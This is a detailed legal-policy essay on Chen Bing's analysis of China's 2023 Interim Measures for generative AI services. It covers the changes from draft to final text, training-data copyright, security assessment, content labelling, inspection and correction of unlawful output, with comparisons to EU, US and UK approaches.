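# Chen Bing on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

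## Who Chen Bing is, what he wrote, and how the regulation changed between draft and final text

Chen Bing (陈兵) is a Chinese legal scholar who specialises in competition law, which covers monopolies and unfair business practices. He is a professor at Nankai University in Tianjin and directs its Competition Law Research Center. The university's staff profile, *Chen Bing* (2021), also lists big data and artificial intelligence among his interests. In 2023 he commented on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, first in the press and then at length. The Measures were China's first regulation written for generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

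### His writings

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the regulation for comment on 11 April 2023. Chen responded with two columns on page A11 of the newspaper China Business News, on 19 and 25 April. One called for a prudent legal framework for AI-generated content, and the other dealt with the public's loss of trust in AI. After the final text was published, he wrote a much longer article for the law journal 中国应用法学 on the rule of law and the normative development of generative AI.

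*Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* (Chen, 2025) appears to be his own English version of that article. He posted it on the preprint server Preprints.org on 14 February 2025 and names no Chinese original in it. The account of his views here is based on this English text, which is rough in places.

The paper dates from around the time the regulation took effect, earlier than its posting date suggests. Its notes cite nothing later than 2023, and it treats the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as still a proposal. Chen's silence about later events is therefore not meaningful. His later work includes an article with Jiaying Chen in the journal Laws (September 2024), which moves on to artificial general intelligence, and one with Dong Siyan on competition between AI models (June 2025).

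### What the regulation is and whom it binds

The Interim Measures are a departmental regulation, meaning that government departments issued them to carry out existing statutes. The heads of seven departments signed the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), on 10 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The departments were the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security.

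The rules bind the provider, meaning the organisation or person who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Where the state has separate rules for news, film or artistic work, those apply. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of official questions and answers, gives the reasons for the rules. It lists false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and discrimination as problems the technology had brought, and cites an instruction from Xi Jinping to value the development of general AI and guard against its risks.

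### From the draft to the final text

The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public. One contributor to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of invited specialists, found it unusual to hold researchers to the draft's standards and noted that every later article mentioned only providers. In the final text, the seven departments exempted companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or apply the technology without offering it to the public. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote that this made the compliance burden much lighter while a model is still in development and brought relief to the many companies that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently.

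The duties also became softer. *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), a lawyer's side-by-side comparison of the two versions, describes the final obligations as more restrained and the tone as more encouraging. For instance, the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy.

The departments removed the draft's own fines and its power to terminate a service. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), where existing law has no express penalty, the authorities now lean towards ordering a correction first, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. Providers can still face penalties under existing statutes.

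The departments also added provisions to support the industry. Chen lists several, including ones on cooperation between companies and universities, independent innovation, international cooperation, computing infrastructure and shared public platforms for training data. He reads these as proof that the state backs the industry.

Not all the changes were concessions, though. Cai's comparison shows that the draft's first article gave only healthy development and standardised use as the regulation's purpose. The final version adds the protection of national security, the public interest and individual rights, and includes the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress among the statutes on which the regulation is based. It also keeps a contested rule that treats the provider as the "content producer" of what its system generates, which makes the provider responsible for that content as its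 maker and not merely as its carrier.

### Three groups of risk

Chen begins his case for regulation by arguing that people have good reason to distrust systems whose workings nobody can inspect, but that if this distrust persists, it will hold back generative AI and, with it, the wider economy. He therefore sorts the risks by cause to find out which ones the law can address.

The legal risks Chen describes are the most familiar. Training a model can mean copying protected works, and its output may resemble someone else's work. Services collect personal information from users who have clicked through a general authorisation, and conversations may end up in the training data. Chen also includes market dominance by large firms among the legal risks.

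The ethical risks arise at each stage of a product's life. During development, a model absorbs the prejudices in human writing. Once it is in use, people produce rumours and fake papers with it. Chen mentions the photographer who won a prize at the Sony contest and then admitted that AI had made the picture. When an injured person seeks a remedy, the designer, producer, distributor and user may all have contributed to the harm, and an opaque algorithm makes causation hard to prove. Chen also worries that developers might use that opacity to tamper with the evidence.

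Under social governance he puts false output, uneven quality and weak human control. His summary table traces each risk to a cause and then to a remedy:

| Group | Risk | Immediate cause | Root cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Intellectual property | Existing law does not fit generative AI | Missing norms | Stronger safety supervision |
| Legal | Data and personal information | No adequate data security system | Missing norms | Stronger safety supervision |
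| Legal | Fair competition | Oligopoly | Missing norms | Stronger safety supervision |
| Ethical | Development stage | Imperfect training, few moral requirements | Missing norms and imperfect training | Supervision and faster technical progress |
| Ethical | Application stage | Faulty rules on using generated content | Missing norms and imperfect training | Supervision and faster technical progress |
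| Ethical | Remedy stage | Missing norms | Missing norms and imperfect training | Supervision and faster technical progress |
| Social | False output | Imperfect training | Imperfect training | Faster technical progress |
| Social | Unreliable output | Imperfect training | Imperfect training | Faster technical progress |
| Social | Weak control | Missing norms | Missing norms | Stronger safety supervision |

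The rows on false and unreliable output matter most for Chen's reading of the regulation. If a model produces false statements because training methods are immature, a legal requirement to be accurate cannot fix the problem, though better engineering might. Chen can therefore call for more supervision and still welcome a less strict accuracy duty.

Some of the sorting is less convincing. He describes weak control as a technical fact, since developers cannot predict what a model will produce from its training data, but then blames it on missing norms. "Safety supervision" is also an odd remedy for oligopoly because, if anything, it adds compliance costs that a large company can bear more easily than a newcomer.

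Chen also suggests that enough computing power could greatly reduce the risks of generative AI. He offers no evidence for this, but it fits his view that China lags in the technology and that a country can govern AI independently only once it has mastered the core technology.

### The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom

Chen compares three foreign models to work out how strict the law should be, and treats the EU's as the strict one. The proposed AI Act sorted systems into four levels, from unacceptable risk, which led to a full or partial ban, down to minimal risk. It put most of its demands on high-risk systems, which needed risk management, checks on training data, traceability and human oversight. A companion proposal on liability would have let courts presume causation in a victim's favour and order providers of high-risk systems to disclose information. Chen reports the view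 that the Act would make AI companies' costs in Europe too high, but he also finds it weak, because providers of high-risk systems would largely assess their own compliance with no outside check.

In Chen's account, the United States intervenes only when it must. He cites a 2020 draft of White House guidance that favoured non-regulatory measures and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose five principles are not binding. This approach leaves companies free but gives the government few ways to ensure that anyone follows the principles. He places the United Kingdom in between. Its March 2023 white paper set out principles for regulators to apply without creating new duties or rights. Chen likes the flexibility but doubts that officials can assess risk anew in every setting without enormous effort.

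Chen concludes that each approach suits its own circumstances and that the strict and permissive models are slowly converging. The evidence since then is mixed. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in spring 2026 to simplify the AI Act, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. This is roughly the adjustment Chen expected from the EU. But *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (孙 and 玉苏甫, 2026) still finds the models diverging, with the United States flexible, the EU strict, and China giving equal weight to development and security.

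That description of China is also the official one, and Chen adopts it as the goal, but not everyone agrees that it describes what China does in practice. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) calls China's approach strategically lenient. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but also leave regulation lagging behind the technology, which could let accidents happen. Chen's comparison does not consider this possibility, because he uses the foreign models to work out what China should do and never assesses China's own conduct on the same scale.

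### Security, reliability and controllability

Chen derives three aims for the law from the comparison and from China's own plans. One is security, which means that collecting data, training the model and having people annotate the data should not cause leaks or spread dangerous information. Security also covers the people around the system, so providers should encrypt their databases and train their staff, and the government should make clear who has which rights and duties.

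By reliability he means that a system stays within law and ethics and produces accurate, fair and safe decisions. Controllability means that human beings, whether providers, users or regulators, keep the right to decide whether and how AI generates anything. Chen treats it as a continuing process and gives it the most practical content. Using ChatGPT as his example, he proposes that:

- the provider assess the risks that remain after all precautions, including bias, privacy and misuse;
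- it keep monitoring the system, repair defects and let users report problems;
- access depend on who the user is and for what purpose, with trained professionals getting more than the general public;
- filters check answers as the system produces them and remove or correct harmful ones.

Chen sets limits on each aim. He argues that security should not be absolute, and that providers should have a defence in cases of force majeure or malicious attack. AI may never be perfect, so the standard of reliability has to change with the technology. Even a controlled system carries some risk. These limits support Chen's position on liability, because a provider who has taken reasonable care can still produce a harmful output.

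### Training costs and the large firms

Chen's background as a competition lawyer shows most clearly in his worry about market power. He points out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is public, but the enormous cost of training keeps newcomers out. Only a few companies can afford it, and they want generative AI chiefly to strengthen their existing businesses. They can then extend their power from one market into another. He names Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI, and notes that Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI and that Google controls DeepMind.

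All of these are American companies or belong to one, which is curious in a commentary on a rule for services in China. Article 4(3) of the rule, reprinted in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), does forbid using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to monopolize or compete unfairly. But Chen's practical proposals from 2023 contain no antitrust measure, only a general call for more sharing of data, algorithms and models.

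Chen filled the gap two years later in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (陈 and 董, 2025), written with Dong Siyan, a doctoral student at Nankai. By then, the argument about cost needed revising. They credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with sharply reducing the cost of training and running models, but argue that the danger of monopoly remains because it now rests on other scarce resources: high-quality data, cloud computing, skilled staff, and chips. They put the world chip share of Nvidia and other leading suppliers at close to 90%. They suggest that merger reviews should consider who controls data and computing power, and that regulators should study the market before harm occurs.

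Like Chen, 王 (2026), in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管*, attributes the problem to large firms' control of data and computing power. This concern has persisted despite the fall in training costs, though its form has changed since Chen described it in 2023.

The later article also contains Chen's most pointed remarks on the Interim Measures as competition law. Chen and Dong praise the Measures for combining strict rules on data use with encouragement to share data lawfully, which helps prevent data monopolies. But they also complain that China's Anti-Monopoly Law and the Interim Measures prohibit algorithmic collusion and data abuse only in principle, with no list of forbidden conduct and no grading by risk.

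### Early law, but modest law

Chen concludes that the law's response should depend on the cause of the problem. Where norms are missing, the law should step in promptly, because delay leaves it unclear who must pay for an infringement and lets distrust grow. Where the technology is immature, the law should stay "modest", because strict commands mostly add cost. "Modest" probably translates 谦抑, a Chinese legal term for the law's self-restraint. Cai used the term to describe the duties in the final text, and Chen and Dong later applied it to antitrust.

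The limits of what lawyers can know are another reason for restraint. Even engineers cannot foresee what a generative AI model will do, so Chen wants legal and technical countermeasures designed together. He does not think legal scholars must master the engineering before they propose rules, because by that standard they could never regulate any industry.

Chen asks legislators to proceed gradually, on clear information and sufficient evidence, but also to act soon enough to prevent large-scale social risks and irreversible damage. These aims can conflict because the technology is so hard to predict that the evidence may not appear until the damage occurs. He gives no general test for deciding when to act. He accepts that some services should be reviewed before the public can use them, but questions how far that review should reach.

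## Preparing a service for release: training data, security assessment and filing

A provider has two sets of duties before the public can use its service. Article 7 of the Interim Measures governs training data. Article 17 requires some providers to assess the security of the service and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Chen supports both articles but has reservations about copyright, which Article 7 leaves unsettled, and about how many services Article 17 should cover.

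### The rule on training data

Article 7 applies to pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of data, and to fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular tasks. Providers must use data and foundation models (large general models on which companies build products) from lawful sources. They must not infringe other people's intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the quality of the data, including its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

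The April draft was stricter and required providers to be able to ensure all four of those qualities, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). No provider that trains on a large part of the web could honestly promise this. The draft also required training data to contain nothing that infringed intellectual property. Cai's comparison shows that the departments replaced this requirement with a duty not to infringe rights that others lawfully hold.

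The difference matters because the draft set a condition on the dataset, so one pirated novel among millions of files would have breached it. The final text sets a condition on what the provider does, and whether training on the novel is infringement depends on copyright law. Zhang points out in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Measures never define infringement, which leaves the question to courts or legislators.

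Article 8 covers data annotation, the tagging of training data by people. Providers must write clear rules for the annotators, train them and spot-check their work. The requirements are slightly stricter than in the draft, since providers must also assess annotation quality and supervise the annotators.

### Chen's middle path on copyright

Chen thinks that using a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, to copy protected works for training a model is likely to infringe copyright. He mentions the case that artists brought against Stability AI in the United States in January 2023. He opposes a blanket exemption for such copying because it would override authors' rights and threaten their livelihoods.

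Chinese scholars had already proposed several solutions. Some would treat crawling for training as fair use, so developers would need no permission and pay nothing. Others prefer a statutory licence, under which the law grants permission in return for payment. They would combine this with collective management, in which one organisation handles the rights of many authors. Chen reports that most scholars hope for some kind of exemption for AI developers.

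Chen proposes that providers should disclose more about what they train on, and that copyright owners should be able to refuse crawling or demand removal. Developers could use a work until its owner objected, so they would not have to negotiate with millions of authors, most of whom they could never find.

The proposal leaves difficult problems unsolved, though. Owners cannot object unless they know that someone has used their work, and the Measures require providers to explain their data only to inspectors, who must keep trade secrets confidential. For Chen's plan to work, providers would have to disclose this information to owners too, but he also worries that too much disclosure would expose companies' technical secrets. Deleting a novel from a dataset does not remove what a finished model has learned from it, and Chen does not say whether the provider would have to retrain the model.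 His plan also pays authors nothing, and it works only if crawling is lawful until someone objects, a rule that a departmental regulation cannot add to the Copyright Law.

Chinese standard-setters have since taken a stricter position than Chen, at least on paper. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the final national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the standard recommends procedures to keep copyrighted works and personally identifiable information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. Chen's approach instead leaves it to the owner to object. CSET doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

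A separate national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, deals only with the security of training data. The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It sets general requirements and specific ones for pre-training and fine-tuning data. The pre-training requirements cover collection, preprocessing and use. The "T" in its number means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it gives providers far more detail than the few lines of Article 7 that were available to Chen.

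### Classifying data and sharing it

Chen's other proposal for training data is to classify it and protect each class accordingly. He suggests sorting it in several ways at once:

- by whose data it is: personal, enterprise or government;
- by how far someone has processed it: raw, processed or derived;
- by the rights attached to it: private personal data, trade secrets or public data.

Regulators would then set a level of protection and sharing rules for each class of data. Chen also wants China to bring its rules on cross-border data closer to those of other countries and to cooperate with them on enforcement.

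The classes overlap. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot, the resulting record is raw data, both personal and enterprise, and may contain a trade secret. Chen does not say which class should prevail, or what a provider may not do with each. A provider can use his scheme to work out what to ask about its data, but not yet to determine whether it may train on that data.

His argument is stronger on the public training-data platform that Article 6 promises. The article also calls for public data to be opened in an orderly way, by class and grade. Chen values public data because it is varied and useful to many people, though he warns that this also makes its security more important. The platform also fits his concern about market power, since a newcomer does not have hundreds of millions of users to gather data from, and a shared pool would narrow that gap a little.

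By 2024 Chen had noticed that privacy law also limits the supply of data. Chinese regulators read the principle of necessity strictly, so an app may not collect personal information merely to improve its service or to develop a new product. Training a model often serves one of those purposes. Chen recognised that relaxing the rule would create new privacy and security risks, and he left open whether it should be relaxed.

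### The ChatGPT leak

Chen misstates a figure in his main example of a data leak. He writes that, according to OpenAI, an incident on 20 March 2023 may have compromised the data of 12% of ChatGPT Plus users. OpenAI's figure was 1.2%, and it covered only the subscribers who were active during a particular nine-hour window.

The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to fetch stored user information. The servers shared a pool of connections. If someone's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the response could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats. Others could have seen a subscriber's name, email address, payment address and the last four digits of a card number, but only if they opened a misdirected confirmation email or visited the subscription page during those hours. OpenAI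 believed the number of people whose data reached someone else was extremely low.

Chen concludes from the incident that data security problems are unavoidable, and the smaller figure is consistent with that. But the leak came from the software that ran the service and did not involve training data, so no rule on what goes into a model would have prevented it. The incident is a better argument for securing databases and systems, which Chen also wants, than for tighter control of training.

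### Which services need an assessment and a filing

Article 17 applies to generative AI services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that can influence what the public thinks or move people to act together. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment under the relevant national rules and file their algorithm under China's 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms. They must update the filing if they change the algorithm and cancel it if they withdraw the service.

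The draft had required both steps of every provider that served the public. Zhang regards the final measures' narrower scope as a considerable relief for start-ups and other firms with few lawyers. The departments also dropped the draft's explicit requirement that providers complete the steps before offering the service. Chen and Zhang both still read the final article as requiring review before release. Zhang describes this review as a licence and says China was the first and only country to demand one for such services.

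The algorithm filing depends heavily on the provider's own account, because the provider submits a self-assessment report through an official online system. The security assessment is more demanding. Zhang cites lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, who found that it required more detailed information and more time than the assessments for earlier online services.

Technical standards have since specified what providers should check. An earlier Chinese standard, which CSET also translated, covers both training data and generated content and lists more than 30 safety risks. Some would be familiar in many countries, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others are specific to China, including how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history. The standard also calls for a security assessment of the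 model's hardware supply chain.

### The cost of review, and the sandbox

Chen says that reviewing a service before release can catch faults in its operation and content and make it more credible and acceptable to users. This follows from his larger argument that distrust will hold the technology back.

He also warns that review raises companies' costs and will slow research and training if it covers too much. He therefore asks regulators to clarify its scope and methods, which he thinks would encourage companies to examine themselves. He repeated the warning in 2024. Chen does not mention that the departments had already narrowed the scope, or say which other services he would exempt. His complaint about unclear scope has some basis, because Article 22 defines generative AI technology, providers and users, but not the phrase about public opinion that determines which services need review.

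Chen criticizes the EU's proposal for relying on self-assessment but does not ask how far China's own process relies on it too. By 2024 he was arguing that outside ethics review binds companies more firmly than self-assessment and self-filing, which suggests he had come to see the same weakness in China.

To reduce the burden, Chen proposes that regulators group companies by size and activity, set different charges for each group, and revise the charges regularly. Article 17 itself sets no charge. A small firm's main expense is more likely to be the work of preparing the assessment, which varying the charges would not reduce.

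His second idea, the regulatory sandbox, would help more. Financial regulators invented the sandbox to let firms test new products for a limited time and on a limited scale, under lighter rules. Chen thinks it suits generative AI because the risks and regulatory boundaries are similarly unclear. Regulators could try out a rule before imposing it on everyone, and companies could show them what the technology can do. He hopes this would keep officials from controlling the industry so tightly that they kill it, which is a familiar pattern in Chinese regulation.

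Governments have begun to try sandboxes. Singapore announced an evaluation sandbox for generative AI in October 2023, and by April 2024 Beijing had published results from a regulatory sandbox at its AI data training base. The Beijing trial shows that a sandbox can work in China at the training stage. It is weaker evidence that one would work for the release of a chatbot, because release exposes the public to what the system produces.

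Chen's sketch omits details that such a trial would need to work, including which duties the regulator would relax, who could take part, and who would compensate a person harmed during the test. Harm would be harder to contain than in a financial trial, where a regulator can cap the money at stake, because a user of a trial chatbot can copy a false or defamatory answer to anyone. The Interim Measures also give regulators no power to suspend the duties they impose, even for a trial, and many of those duties come from statutes that a ministry cannot waive. A sandbox with real exemptions would probably need authority from the National People's Congress or a new AI law.

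A company can also test a model privately without a sandbox, since the Measures do not apply until it offers the service to the public. The sandbox would be useful only when a company wants to learn from real users but is not ready for a full release.

### Zhang's objection

Zhang thinks the Measures mostly restate existing law and offer the public little protection. The argument draws on the legal theorist Richard McAdams, who holds that laws change behaviour by conveying information and helping people coordinate, as well as by threatening punishment. In Zhang's view, the new element was the message to investors, who could see how much the departments had removed from the draft.

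The timing supports this reading. Between 2020 and 2022, the government's campaign against large technology companies reduced their market value by more than $1 trillion, and in June 2023 youth unemployment exceeded 20%. Investors had reason to fear another campaign. Zhang sees the final text as a compromise between the Cyberspace Administration and departments that wanted faster development, which made the signal more believable than a speech would have been. But Zhang adds that an interim regulation is a weaker commitment.

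The objection is strongest on copyright, because Article 7 gives an author whose novel ends up in a training set no protection beyond what copyright law already gave. It looks weaker on Article 17, since a licence that no other country requires is not a light burden. But Zhang also argues that China combines strict control of information with friendly treatment of industry, and the licence is part of the control of information. A product needs the licence because of its influence on public opinion, regardless of how safe it is for users. A chatbot that discussed public affairs would need a review even if it handled personal data impeccably, while one that leaked its customers' addresses might not need one if it never touched on public affairs.

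This is a problem for Chen because most of the benefits he expects from review, such as reliability and explainability, would matter just as much for the second chatbot. The later standards partly address Zhang's objection, since they cover bias and personal information as well as politics. How much they protect anyone depends on enforcement, and CSET is doubtful about that.

### A small firm with a chatbot

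Suppose a company of ten people has built a cooking assistant that will also chat about anything else. It fine-tuned another company's model on recipes from the web and emails from its customers, and it now wants to open the service to the public.

| What the firm has | What the Measures ask | What Chen would change |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Make sure it comes from a lawful source | Nothing specific |
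| 50,000 crawled recipes, some with protected text and photographs | Do not infringe copyright | Disclose the sources and respect owners who refuse or demand removal |
| 2,000 customer emails | Get consent or find another legal ground | Classify them by owner, processing and rights, and protect them to match |
| Hired annotators | Write rules, train them and check their work | Nothing specific |
| A bot that will discuss any subject | Assess its security and file its algorithm, if it can influence opinion or mobilise people | Clarify the scope, match charges to the firm's size and allow a limited trial |

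The firm's hardest decision, in the last row, is whether Article 17 applies. An assistant that will discuss any subject can discuss politics, so the cautious course is to assume that the article applies and prepare the assessment. If the firm decides otherwise and the regulator disagrees, the firm may have to suspend the service. The clearer scope Chen calls for would help even if the firm had to file, because it could budget for the work from the start. For now, the firm could also restrict the bot to cooking, which would strengthen its argument that Article 17 does not apply. It would still have to settle the copyright question for its recipes. The recommended standard calls for explicit permission, while Chen would let the firm proceed until an owner objected.

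## Running the service: accuracy, content labels, inspection and correction of unlawful output

Once a service is open to the public, the provider has to keep watch over what it produces. Four duties matter most: making the output more accurate, labelling it as AI-generated, explaining the system to inspectors, and correcting it when it produces something unlawful. All four were in the April draft. Han Kun's comparison of the two versions shows that the departments rewrote three of them and kept the labelling duty as it was:

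| Duty | Draft of April 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate; take measures to prevent false information (Article 4) | Take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
| Content labels | Label images, videos and other content under the rules on deep synthesis (Article 16) | The same (Article 12) |
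| Inspection | Provide, as the authorities require, information that could affect users' trust or choices (Article 17) | Cooperate with inspections and explain the training data and algorithm; inspectors must keep secrets (Article 19) |
| Correction | Besides filtering, use retraining or similar means to stop non-compliant content recurring within three months (Article 15) | Promptly stop and remove unlawful content, correct the system by retraining or similar means, and report to the authorities (Article 14) |

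### Accuracy

Chen objects to the draft on practical grounds. The mainstream models of 2023 could not tell true statements from false ones as a person can, so a provider that had to guarantee true answers would need staff to check them by hand. Chen expects this to slow the service, make it worse for users and require a great deal of money and labour from companies. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day and each answer takes one minute to check, the provider needs about 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

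Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun raised a similar objection in their bilingual commentary on the draft. They thought it practically impossible to ensure that generated content was true, and noted that the draft did not define "false information". They also worried that constant review would expose business users' confidential information. Chen does not make this last point, but it supports his argument, because checking by hand means strangers read people's conversations.

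Chen presents the final wording of the accuracy duty as the solution, but he never says which measures count as effective, even though his heading is about making the duty concrete. Providers have options between guaranteeing accuracy and hiring large numbers of checkers. A legal chatbot could answer only from a database of statutes and show the passage it relied on, while a story-writing tool would hardly need to be accurate. The phrase about the type of service allows for this difference.

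The real-time filter that Chen proposes should work better for offensive answers than for misleading ones. To catch a misleading answer, the filter would have to distinguish truth from falsehood, which Chen says the models cannot do.

The final text is also less lenient than Chen's account suggests. Article 4 still forbids generating "false and harmful information" that other laws prohibit, with no exception for a provider that took effective measures. Chen does not discuss this ban. It might cover an invented report of a bank run, whereas a wrong oven temperature would come under the softer accuracy duty. A provider cannot know in advance which kind of mistake its model will make, so it still has reason to check sensitive subjects closely.

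### Content labels

Article 12 requires providers to label generated content under China's deep synthesis rules, which cover generated or edited text, voices, faces and images. Chen's article does not discuss this duty. His passage on inspection mentions "labeling rules", but these are instructions for people who tag training data. He has no known published view on content labels, though his newspaper columns of April 2023 may contain one.

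Chen describes the problem that labels are meant to solve. He repeats the Sony prize-winner's remark that people cannot currently recognise AI-made content, and adds that false output from large models is harder to identify than older disinformation and expensive to check. These remarks would support a labelling duty, but he does not draw that conclusion.

On 25 August 2023, ten days after the Interim Measures took effect, a national standards committee published the first detailed guidance, a method for tagging AI content, according to the legal blog post Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* (2023). Much fuller rules, consisting of a set of labelling measures and a compulsory national standard, took effect on 1 September 2025, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains.

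The 2025 rules require two kinds of label. The text reprinted in Zhejiang A&F University's *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法* defines a visible label as one that users can clearly notice, such as a line at the start of a text or a spoken notice in a recording. Providers must add visible labels if the deep synthesis rules list their type of service. A hidden label goes into the file's data, where users would not easily notice it. Platforms must verify and preserve labels, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

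The major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items within four months, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). Hidden labels also help investigators. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University described a cross-border fake-news case in which tracing responsibility took 12 hours instead of the usual 72. But Xinhua also found label-removal tools on sale from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and reported that experts wanted clearer penalties. The law-journal article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* criticises the measures for giving different parties overlapping duties and for having no rules on remedies.

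Even an intact label helps only if viewers notice it and understand what it means. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (October 2026), a commentary in Workers' Daily (工人日报) on why labels still fail to stop false information, describes many poor boys, all AI-generated and all called Xiaohai, who wept on short-video platforms about their hard lives. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and some took the train alone to visit.

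### Inspection and trade secrets

The draft required providers to supply information that could affect users' trust or choices, but did not make clear who would receive it. This information covered the source, scale, type and quality of the training data, the annotation rules, and the basic algorithms. In the final text, the departments removed the reference to users and made the duty part of official inspections. Providers must explain much the same things when inspectors ask, and give them "necessary" technical and data support.

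Chen supports inspecting the training process because he thinks it protects personal information earlier, before a leak forces people to seek a remedy. He also expects it to make users trust the product more. But he rejects absolute transparency, which he considers bad for innovation, and he approves of the confidentiality duty that the departments added. This duty binds the bodies and people who take part in security assessments and inspections, and it covers state secrets, trade secrets, privacy and personal information.

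The effect on trust is doubtful, because users never see what the inspectors see. They have to trust the inspectors instead.

Chen also wants clearer limits on what inspectors may demand. He warns that a company that has to reveal the key parts of its algorithm could lose its technical secrets and suffer irreparable damage. His concern is reasonable because the text's only limit on technical support is that it be "necessary". Inspectors might reasonably ask which websites a company crawled, but it is much less clear whether they could also demand the source code or a copy of the finished model.

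The number of possible inspectors makes confidentiality more pressing. Article 16 names eight kinds of department that can supervise generative AI, from the internet regulator to the press and publication authorities. Ding (2025), in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes this supervision as fragmented. Each additional department that holds a company's secrets increases the risk of a leak, and a confidentiality duty helps only if the company can find out who leaked them.

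Chen does not propose where to draw the line. One workable rule would let any competent department ask for a written description of the data and the algorithm, but let officials examine the code only if they had a specific suspicion, and perhaps only on the company's premises. This would protect secrets better than confidentiality alone, because officials would take fewer of them away.

### Correcting unlawful output

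Chen writes that the draft's three-month clause dealt with a key problem of generative AI, and that the departments deleted it because it was unworkable. He gives no source for that reason, and the clause was only partly deleted. The final text of the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* still requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to correct the system through "model optimisation training" or other measures.

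The draft set a deadline for providers to prevent the recurrence of any content that fell short of the regulation. The final text drops the deadline and requires only that providers take corrective measures against unlawful content. It is stricter in one respect, because providers must now report to the authorities.

The original clause would have been hard to obey. If a chatbot explains how to forge an official stamp, the provider can block that question with a filter the same day, but another user can ask it in different words. Retraining makes the answer less likely but does not guarantee that it will never return, and three months may be too short to retrain a large model and test it properly.

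But the draft had the advantage that an inspector could come back after three months and ask the chatbot about stamps again. Under the final text, the inspector has to judge whether the provider's measures were good enough, and Article 14 gives no standard. That makes Chen's main proposal, a way to verify corrections, more useful than he seems to have realised. He proposes setting a minimum technical threshold and monitoring the system both on a schedule and at irregular intervals. Testers would test it by hand and in simulations, and the provider would go through a transitional period of supervision after each correction.

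Much of what this requires already exists. Ding reports that the national standard on basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, calls for a bank of security-test questions, and that provincial and central internet regulators test large models before their filing is complete. After a correction, regulators could rerun these tests and add the reported question in many different wordings.

Such tests can show that a problem has come back, but they cannot prove that it is gone. If the corrected model still explains the forgery once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 500 times has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 attempts. Over a million attempts by users, the model would give the answer about 1,000 times. Regulators would therefore have to set an acceptable failure rate for each kind of content, and Chen suggests no figures.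 The same difficulty affects his idea, in his discussion of liability, that providers might promise not to repeat infringing output.

Other Chinese scholars have proposed alternatives to retraining. Liu Xuerong (2024), in *从失范到规范*, recommends that regulators use machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, and prompt engineering, which steers a model through the instructions it is given. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* proposes continuous evaluation of content and feedback, borrowing from "constitutional AI", a method that trains a model to follow written principles. Article 14 allows all of these, because it mentions retraining only as an example.

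### Chen's wider proposals on supervision

Chen would also apply his varied charges to everyday supervision, because there are many services and the government's resources are limited. Company size is a simple but poor guide to how closely a service needs watching, since ten people can run a chatbot that gives medical advice to a million. The Interim Measures provide for supervision by class and grade, and grading by risk would make better use of officials' time. Chen accepts that regulators must understand the risks of AI systems before his plan can work.

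He also hopes that competition and price comparison will bring costs down, but he does not explain who would compete. Companies cannot choose their regulator, though they could choose among private testing firms, which might then attract customers by being lenient.

Chen's proposal to write legal rules into code is practical for only some of the duties. He wants machine-readable rules that computers can enforce, which he thinks would remove the subjectivity of human interpretation. A program can check whether a file contains a hidden label or whether a provider answered a complaint on time. But someone has to interpret "effective measures" before a program can apply it, and whoever writes the code then makes that judgement for everyone. The proposal also conflicts with his view that the final wording of the accuracy duty suits immature technology because it is flexible. Turning that wording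 into fixed instructions would remove much of the flexibility.

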